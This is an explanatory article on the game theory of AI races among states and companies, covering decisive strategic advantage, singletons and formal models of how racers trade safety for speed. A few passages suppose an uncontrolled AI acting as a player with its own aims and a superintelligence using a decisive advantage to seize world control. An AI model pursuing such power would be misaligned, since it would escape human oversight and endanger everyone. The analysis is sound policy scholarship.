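# Game theory of AI races among several powers, and when one of them could gain a decisive strategic advantage

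## What do "multipolar" and "decisive strategic advantage" mean?

An AI race is a competition among states or companies to be first to build some very capable form of artificial intelligence. The game theory of AI races studies how each competitor's best choice (hurry, hold back, attack, make a deal) depends on what it expects the others to choose. Some authors define the goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most or all economically and militarily relevant cognitive work at human level. Others define it as superintelligence (ASI), which greatly exceeds human performance in almost every cognitive domain.

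In a multipolar scenario, several actors hold comparable advanced AI and none of them can dominate the others. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if it is so far ahead that it can dominate everybody else. International-relations scholars usually use "multipolar" for a world of three or more great powers and "bipolar" for a world of two. Writers on AI tend to use "multipolar" for both, and many of their formal models have only two players.

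The idea of a decisive lead entered American policy debate in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance over everyone without it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote all three in *The Manhattan Trap*, in arguing that a race for such a lead would be self-defeating.

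### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theorists describe a situation by its players, their strategies and their payoffs. A player is anyone whose choice affects the result. A strategy is a complete plan of action, which in the simplest games is a single choice such as "race" or "restrain". A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, for whatever reason.

A strategy is dominant if it serves a player better than any alternative no matter what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome can still be bad for every player.

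In the tables below, state A picks a row and state B picks a column. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, with 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore dominant for A, and by the same reasoning for B, so both race and get 2 when they could each have had 3. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues at the RAND Corporation play a game of this kind a hundred times in early 1950, and the pair did not settle into the constant defection that the theory prescribes. The Internet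 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* separates the question of whether the equilibrium choice is rational from the question of whether people make it.

Exchange the 3s and the 4s and the result is a coordination game, which also goes by the names stag hunt and trust dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A wants to restrain if B restrains and to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Both players prefer mutual restraint, but they can still end up racing if each fears being the only one to hold back. How confident A must be that B will restrain depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not only on their order. If the numbers in the table are real quantities, A does better on average by restraining as long as it thinks B is more than 50% likely to restrain. If the worst outcome,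 restraining alone, is worth −5 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 87.5%.

Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma in the bottom two payoffs, because here the worst outcome for each player is that both race:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
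| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Neither player has a dominant strategy. In two of the equilibria, one side races and the other gives way, and each player prefers the one in which it races. In a third, both choose at random. With these payoffs, each races half the time, so both race and crash one time in four, even though neither has miscalculated.

The three games also differ in what happens when one player moves first and the other can see the move. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome stays the same, since the second player defects whatever the first has done, and the first player knows it. In the coordination game, the problem mostly goes away, because the first player shows restraint and the second follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also draws this contrast between the two games. In chicken, whoever commits to racing first wins. It therefore matters a good deal which game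 fits AI, and Katzke and Futerman argue for the coordination game.

### Who the players are

The players in these models are usually states. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states that control AI laboratories, data centres and chip factories could afford a first superintelligence project. But treating a state as one player is a simplification, because the few people who controlled such a system would have as large an advantage over their own country as the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman warn that this group could use the system for a coup.

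Companies build most AI systems, but the group that builds a system may not be the group that controls it. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that a government that expects a company to succeed could monitor it or take it over. In a guest contribution to the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could dominate on its own. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same arithmetic, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need a 100-fold jump.

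An AI system that nobody controls would also be a player, with its own aims. But however capable a system is, it has to act as a unit to count as a player. KatjaGrace points out that the copies of an AI program might together outperform all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners would be directing them toward different goals.

### Singleton, DSA and two narrower terms

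The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the main vocabulary. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom also counts a moral code, if everyone found it in their interest to follow and it coordinated behaviour across world society. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

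Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, and he lists dangerous arms races first. His argument against a singleton is that if it goes bad, there is no other decision-maker to limit the damage. When a single state ruins itself, other states can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers.

A singleton is a condition of the whole world, and a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a position from which one actor could bring it about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has chapters titled "Decisive Strategic Advantage" and "Multipolar Scenarios". It defines a DSA as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is the actor that holds them. Because the definition is about capacity, an actor could have a DSA and leave it unused.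 A singleton could also come about by treaty without anyone ever having had a DSA.

A country can be much more powerful than its rivals and still lack a DSA. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the United States would not have one if it could win any war but only with sizable losses, or if it dominated every negotiation but still had to compromise. He also distinguishes the claim that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a DSA from the claim that the United States could build it under present conditions and soon enough to justify the investment. Advocates of racing tend to conflate the two claims, and he doubts the second.

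Two related terms are narrower than Bostrom's. Katzke and Futerman use "decisive military advantage" to mean that the first state with superintelligence could overwhelm the armed forces of states without it. They give two conditions for it. Military capability would have to increase suddenly, since a gradual increase would let other states keep pace or interfere. The new capability would also have to undermine existing deterrents, especially a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

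*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from RAND, describes an economic counterpart to DSA, in which an early lead in AI reinforces itself. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use brings experience and income, and the income pays for more hardware. Eventually, no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in a strategically useful time, though a large outside shock still could. Sytsma uses a 100-fold income gap between the two blocs to classify the most severe cases in his simulations, but not to define the term. He presents the economic advantage as a possible consequence of a DSA, but also as something that could grow from a much smaller initial advantage.

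Neither of the narrower advantages, military or economic, guarantees domination. An army that can destroy every rival force may still be unable to govern those it defeats. In the comments under KatjaGrace's post, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's.

### Three links

Whether an AI race could end with one power in charge depends on whether a lead grows, whether the leader can turn it into power over rivals, and whether the leader uses that power.

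In Bostrom's historical examples, as summarized by KatjaGrace, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead that small has to grow to become a decisive strategic advantage, which requires either that AI progress speed up sharply or that the leader's gains compound faster than rivals can copy them.

Once a lead has grown, it must still give the leader power over its rivals, including those that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and, in his judgement, failed to impose the political result it wanted. He adds North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age tools and have violently repelled attempts at contact. The island is weak evidence, as he partly concedes, because no industrial country stood to gain much by subduing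 it. The wars are better evidence, but they too reveal more about how much loss and harm a strong state will accept than about the most it could do. What it will accept is the relevant limit for a state that wants its values to prevail by morally tolerable means.

Finally, the holder has to be willing and able to use its advantage. Sytsma describes his economic advantage as a capacity for dominance and treats the political intent to exercise it as a separate matter. The standard historical example is the United States in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post suggests that it could have dominated the world and chose not to. Another replies that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. If the second commenter is right, the example is weak evidence of American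 restraint, because the bomb would not have given the United States dominance anyway. A third observes that a government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of world hegemony and destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. That fits Bostrom's view, as KatjaGrace reports it, that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to turn a DSA into a singleton.

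Growth and conversion give a power a DSA, and using the DSA creates a singleton. If each step had an even chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the probability of a DSA would be one in four, and the probability of a singleton created through a DSA would be one in eight. Rivals cannot verify whether a leader intends to use a DSA, so the prospect of one may be enough to alarm them.

Race models generally take all this as given. The modeller assigns one payoff to finishing first and another to seeing a rival finish first, and the gap between them is the winner's advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 4 − 1 = 3. If leads in AI fade, so that racing alone is worth only 2.5, mutual restraint is worth more, at 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. If falling behind also does little harm, so that its payoff rises from 1 to 2.5, the winner's advantage is zero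 and restraint is dominant, so neither state has a reason to race.

The conclusions of such models therefore depend on whether a DSA is possible, which the models do not establish. Katzke and Futerman openly assume a decisive military advantage without arguing for it, because they want to show that a race is unwise even on the racers' own premises. Players act on the payoffs they expect, so two states that wrongly expect a DSA will race as hard as if they were right. Mateusz thinks they could end up in something like the Cold War's nuclear stand-off, better armed than before but with neither able to dominate the other.

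## How much safety do racers give up to win?

The states in the games above could only race or restrain, but in practice a developer can also choose how carefully to race. Every test it skips saves time and raises the chance of an accident, which could hurt everyone if the AI is powerful enough. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of this trade-off that can be solved by hand, and several later models build on it.

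### The basic model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to µ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

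A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between the teams, and it is the same quantity as the winner's advantage. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The model excludes values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

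The remaining number, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.1, even the least skilled team can overtake the most skilled one by being slightly less careful. If µ is 10, the skill gap between two teams averages more than 3, so dropping precautions seldom decides the race.

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is that the AI is less safe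 in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

s = µ/(en), capped at 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not those of its rivals. More capable teams choose more safety and still win. Balancing gain against cost as before gives se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. A straight line solves this equation:

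s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1.

With the same numbers as before, a team's safety level is half its capability (s = x/2). The winner of a two-team race has a capability of 2/3 on average, and so a safety level of 1/3, which makes the risk of disaster 0.67.

Finally, suppose that everyone knows every capability, and that the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can still win if it sets its own safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. That would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its safety until the two are equal, which happens at

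s = Δ/e, capped at 1.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1** | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1** | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| **2 teams, e = 1, µ = 3** | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

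Nobody has measured µ or e for a real AI race, so the model can support comparisons but not forecasts. In the model, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, but if teams know only their own capabilities and µ is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because five teams are very unlikely to all be weak.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

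A team that does not know how capable it is cannot tell whether reducing safety would change the result. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones reduce safety the most, because they seldom win and so seldom suffer the harm from an unsafe AI. This also brings their scores closer to those of the strong teams. In the two-team example, the possible scores span a range of 1 when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, but only 0.5 when each knows its own. A small cut in safety then overtakes a rival twice as often, so even strong teams face pressure to make one.

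Teams that know each other's capabilities face a different danger, because two of them may discover they are nearly level. At high µ, this is the more serious danger. When teams know only their own capability, a very unsafe winner requires all n teams to be weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. When they know every team's capability, it requires only that the top two be close, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% in the first case and 9.7% in the second.

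The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* claims that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. That would make such knowledge what Bostrom calls an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm by spreading. The paper's formulas support a narrower claim. At µ = 1 and e = 1, learning the rival's capability adds nothing to the risk, and at e = 0.5 it lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.42. Complete ignorance is never worse than knowledge in the formulas, but this is the least practical result, since a laboratory can hardly avoid learning how good it is. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust-building, so hiding capabilities might reduce corner-cutting but also make an agreement harder to reach.

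### A lead as a safety budget

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), so a larger lead lets it take more precautions. At e = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and leaves an 80% risk of disaster. At e = 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.4, and at e = 0.2 it gives complete safety. When enmity is below 1, the leader's safety level can exceed its lead because the runner-up is taking some precautions too. Anything that shrinks the lead, such as theft of the leader's methods, also lowers the leader's safety.

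The model assumes that all teams feel the same enmity, but the derivation of Δ/e uses only the runner-up's payoffs. If enmities differ, the runner-up's enmity therefore limits how careful the leader can be. A leader whose victory would frighten its rival less can be more careful, however much the leader dislikes that rival. Teams can also differ in how much they mind a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) assumes that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do. In its model, a democracy then takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy.

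*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the argument to the United States and China, and suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if lagging behind seemed unacceptable. In the model, officials have less reason to accept that risk if they believe their rival is months behind than if they believe the two countries are level.

A real leader might also choose not to use its lead to take more precautions. In the model, winning is worth the same whatever the margin, so the leader has no other use for its lead. But a state that hopes for a decisive strategic advantage wants to finish far ahead, and every precaution reduces its margin.

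### When luck also matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of their model, for two states, but let luck play a part. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the probability that the first one wins is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m = 1, 73% if m = 10 and 99% if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

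Low decisiveness makes racers more careful, because skipping a precaution adds little to their chance of winning. It also gives careless laggards a better chance of winning, which reduces safety. In most of the settings that Emery-Xu and colleagues tried, the extra care has the larger effect.

Whether states should reveal their capabilities also depends on decisiveness. When two states disclose their capabilities, both relax if they find they are far apart and cut corners if they find they are close. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, disclosure reduces the risk when m is below 6 and increases it when m is above 6. At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 65% of the time, so disclosure can increase the risk even in a race that is not very predictable. The increase may be small, though. At these settings, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of 0.49 whether or not the states disclose,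 so any increase at intermediate values of m must fade as luck disappears.

Nobody knows the value of m for AI. An earlier draft of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), connects m to how progress happens. If powerful AI comes from running known methods on more computing power, the race is decisive, because whoever has more chips and better engineers can expect to win. If it depends on an undiscovered algorithm, a smaller project might find the algorithm first, so the race is less decisive. By this reasoning, a race that depends on a sudden, unpredictable breakthrough is safer than one that depends on steady scaling, though the breakthrough would also leave less time to prepare.

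The published paper's historical evidence is suggestive at best. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was spending heavily on a secret project. The project later carried out its first test even though some of its scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This change is consistent with a rise in decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which raised enmity, so the effects of the two can't be separated in this case.

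The paper's example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Most of the build-up therefore came after the mistake was discovered, so fear of being behind cannot explain all of it.

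Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a laboratory that finishes second may also run dangerous tests. If both sides' precautions count equally, each side has less reason to take them, because its rival gets part of the benefit. In a race without luck, with µ = 1, e = 1 and neither state knowing its own or its rival's capability, this cuts the safety level each state chooses from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%.

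### When sharing safety knowledge backfires

In the basic model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If research halved that loss for every team, the effect would be the same as doubling µ, because safety would then matter half as much relative to capability. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk would fall from 0.50 to 0 if neither knows any capability, even its own, from 0.67 to 0.33 if each knows only its own, and from 0.67 to 0.42 if each knows both. If safety didn't lower the score, or made a system work better, teams would have no reason to skimp on it. By this reasoning, a leader should share its safety techniques with every other team.

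That conclusion depends on the assumption that some team always builds the AI, whatever the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can wait instead. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in any period. A state can hold off, deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build, or, once it has reached level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3 it can deploy safely. Below that, a more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, and a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1.

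In one example, e is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. A weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the risk from deploying a state's most powerful version is above roughly 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, then deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below roughly 17%, both deploy their most powerful version straight away. If it is between those thresholds, the laggard waits but the leader does not.

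Suppose the leader finds a way to cut that risk from 22% to 16% and shares it. Each deployment is now safer, but both states stop waiting. With the paper's other settings, the probability that the race ends in disaster works out to about 4% before the discovery and about 17% after it.

Economists call this risk compensation, meaning that people who are better protected take more chances. States can take more chances only if they were holding back to begin with. Bitter rivals may already be deploying the most dangerous versions they have, in which case safer technology means fewer disasters. So sharing safety knowledge is most likely to backfire between moderately hostile rivals, who are still cautious, and most likely to help between bitter ones. Stafford and colleagues suggest withholding small improvements until they add up to a large one, or making weaker versions safer so that states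 prefer to use those.

The example assumes that states settle on the safest equilibrium whenever there are several. If distrust has already pushed them into a more dangerous one, they are less cautious to begin with, so a safety technique can reduce their caution by less. A leader deciding whether to share a technique would therefore want to know whether its rival is exercising any caution.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that offers a laggard other technology if the laggard stays out of the dangerous part of the race. This policy differs from sharing capability.

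The option to deploy early also weakens the idea that a longer lead leaves more room for safety. In the basic model, a longer lead never makes the winner less safe. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the effect of a longer lead depends on how the laggard reacts. A laggard with no real chance of winning gives up, and the race is fairly safe. But a laggard that hates to lose, and whose cruder technology might still work, has a reason to deploy it at once despite the risk. If it caught up, it would be more careful, because it could get the same performance at lower risk. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader when enmity is high and the laggard is capable.

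*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Fear of falling behind helped drive the unsafe choices, which participants' taste for risk alone did not explain. An evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread, reproduced the pattern. Results from people playing a simplified game may not carry over to governments, but they are some evidence against the view that only reckless actors cut corners on safety.

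### Changing the price of computing power

Governments can also influence a race by changing the cost of taking part. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model competitors who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If the competitors are alike, a higher price for computing power makes them safer only when performance scales faster than safety. If safety scales faster, a higher price makes the race more dangerous. This result applies to price rises that affect everyone equally, such as a worldwide tax on AI chips. Export controls affect only one side, so they would need a separate calculation.

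A large enough subsidy to a single competitor can bring the probability of disaster arbitrarily close to zero, which fits the idea that a long lead lets a competitor put more effort into safety. Smaller subsidies are less reliable. They usually help when they go to a competitor that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do. Subsidizing one that is only somewhat more worried often increases the danger, and subsidizing one that is only somewhat more productive can do so too. A government that backs its national champion because the company seems a little more responsible than its foreign rivals could therefore make disaster more likely.

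### If racers can change their speed

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its level of precautions only once. They picture teams repeatedly lowering their precautions a little in response to one another, but they solve only for the equilibrium where this stops. Real developers see what their rivals release and can slow down or speed up in response.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to racing at full speed, while safety research advances at a constant rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. When the firms are level with each other, they may both pause while their lead over safety research is small enough, and race once it is too large. There is also an equilibrium in which both firms race, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

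Repeated choices also change the value of secrecy. In a single-move race with high decisiveness, hiding capabilities can stop two close rivals from cutting corners, since knowing how close they are may make both more reckless. When the choice repeats, a firm that slows down needs some assurance that the other has slowed down as well. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in a game of this kind. Whether secrecy helps therefore depends on whether the rivals are trying to cooperate.

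## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The payoffs determine whether two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. If the rivals trust each other, they can keep an agreement to slow down in a coordination game, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Both games can end in a race, so seeing states race is not enough to tell which game they are in.

### A test with four numbers

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries, exactly one of which will develop AGI. Each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, between a normal pace of development (restraint) and a faster one that puts less into reducing risk (racing). The country that develops AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B, from adopting what its rival has built. If both choose the same pace,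 each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one races, the restrained country's chance falls to x. If either races, both lose c when AGI arrives, where c represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. If both restrain, each expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A country that races alone expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − c = 76 − c, and its restrained rival expects 44 − c. The countries are alike, so the table needs to give only the payoff of the one choosing the row:

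| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 60 | 44 − c |
| **Race** | 76 − c | 60 − c |

Against a restrained rival, racing gains 16 and costs c. If c is below 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 16, it is a coordination game. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game if the left side is smaller. The left side is the extra chance of finishing first multiplied by the winner's advantage. Since a restrained country already has an even chance against a restrained rival, racing can add at most another 50 percentage points, so the temptation can never exceed half the winner's advantage. Here that ceiling is 40.

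Mutual racing is an equilibrium for any value of c. If its rival races, a power loses c whether or not it races too. It gets 60 − c by racing and 44 − c by not racing, so racing is better by 16.

That result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues say they would like to relax. Suppose one racer lowers everyone's payoff by 10 and two racers lower it by 30. A country still does better by racing if its rival holds back (66 against 60), but it does better by holding back if its rival races (34 against 30). The game is now chicken, in which one country races and the other gives way. If the reductions are 20 and 40, restraint is dominant. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they base that judgment on a model in which the reduction is the same however many countries race.

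In the coordination game with these numbers, a country should restrain if it thinks the probability that its rival will restrain is above 16/c. The trust required falls as the race becomes more frightening, from 80% when c is 20 to 50% when c is 32 and 10% when c is 160.

The model also assumes that both countries have the same beliefs. If instead one thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the first will race whatever the second does. The second knows this and races too, although it would have preferred joint restraint. Persuading only one government of the danger therefore does not prevent a race.

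### When the choice repeats

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, so one that defects today may face a response later. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both players still defect throughout. Each will defect in the last round whatever happened before, so cooperating in the round before it gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows when the game will end, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation.

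In Abraham and colleagues' model, the game ends when AGI arrives, which happens in each round with probability h. If AGI doesn't arrive, the countries collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress and choose again whether to race or hold back. Abraham and colleagues examine the grim trigger strategy, in which a country holds back until the other races once, then races in every later round.

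With the numbers above and c set at 10, the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma. This example assumes for now that interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. A country that breaks away has one round to itself and gains 16 if AGI arrives in that round, so its expected gain is 16h, where h is the chance of that happening. From then on both countries race, and it loses 10 whenever AGI comes. Restraint therefore holds while 16h is less than 10, or h is below 62.5%. If h is 5%, the expected gain from breaking away is only 0.8. If h is 80%, the gain is 12.8 and restraint breaks down. As AGI comes closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish a country that breaks away.

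Restraint is harder to sustain if both countries can foresee the round in which h will pass the limit. They then expect a race from that round on, so neither has any future restraint to lose by defecting in the round before, and both defect. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they race from the start, just as they would if they knew which round was the last. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping h constant. Uncertainty about the timing would weaken the effect.

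Interim returns can make restraint easier or harder to sustain. If slow development pays better from year to year, countries have a reason to hold back while AGI is far off. But racing might well pay better, since a faster developer has better products to sell. Suppose each country earns 1 per round if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone earns 3 and one that holds back alone earns nothing. The grim trigger then works only if h is between about 12% and 54%. If h is lower, countries worry little about AGI and race for the income, while if it is higher, they race for AGI.

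The threat also fails if nobody notices the defection. With h at 20%, one undetected round of racing is worth 3.2. AGI has a 67% chance of arriving within five rounds, so five undetected rounds are worth 10.8, which is more than the punishment. The whole argument therefore depends on some form of verification.

### A leader and a laggard

In RAND's model, the two countries are equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one be ahead and examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

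The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's lead. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe gives both −C. Each state either pauses, with a safety level s of 1, or races, with s = 0.85. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters, so a racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

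1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while the other pauses adds 0.15 to its score, which is the amount of safety it has given up. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, somebody always wins, so σ in practice measures luck, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. It corresponds to the inverse of decisiveness, m, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model (m = 1/σ).

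If two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each wins half the time and gets an average of 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time and gets an average of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so mutual pausing is then stable. Against a racing rival, racing yields 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing yields 0.182 − 0.1226C, so pausing is better only when C is above about 8.9.

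When C is 1.6, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. Armstrong and colleagues' most hostile teams, for whom defeat is as bad as disaster, have a C of 0. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a coordination game. At a C of 2, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 79% likely to pause. That threshold drops quickly, to 48% at a C of 3 and 20% at a C of 5.

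Above 8.9, restraint is dominant, which never happens in RAND's game. The games differ because a state that pauses in this model still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. In RAND's game, the danger already exists once the rival races.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption both states race. In Trust they face a coordination game. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony both pause. Their formulas, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, put the boundaries at these values of C:

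| Lead (leader's chance of winning if both choose alike) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (50%)** | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| **0.1 (73%)** | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| **0.2 (88%)** | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The laggard is the main obstacle to a pause. As its rival's lead grows from 0 to 0.2, the C at which the laggard will join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6. It has little to protect, because it would probably lose a careful race, and with W at 1 losing is worth nothing to it. The leader becomes easier to persuade, and at a lead of 0.2 it may pause even while the laggard races, although this lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 62%.

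A lower winner's advantage makes restraint easier. With W at 0.7, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More luck also lowers them, to 0.8 and 2.2 with σ at 0.2. The 15% risk is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as human extinction. If racing carried a 5% risk and gained correspondingly less speed, mutual pausing would require a C of 2.9.

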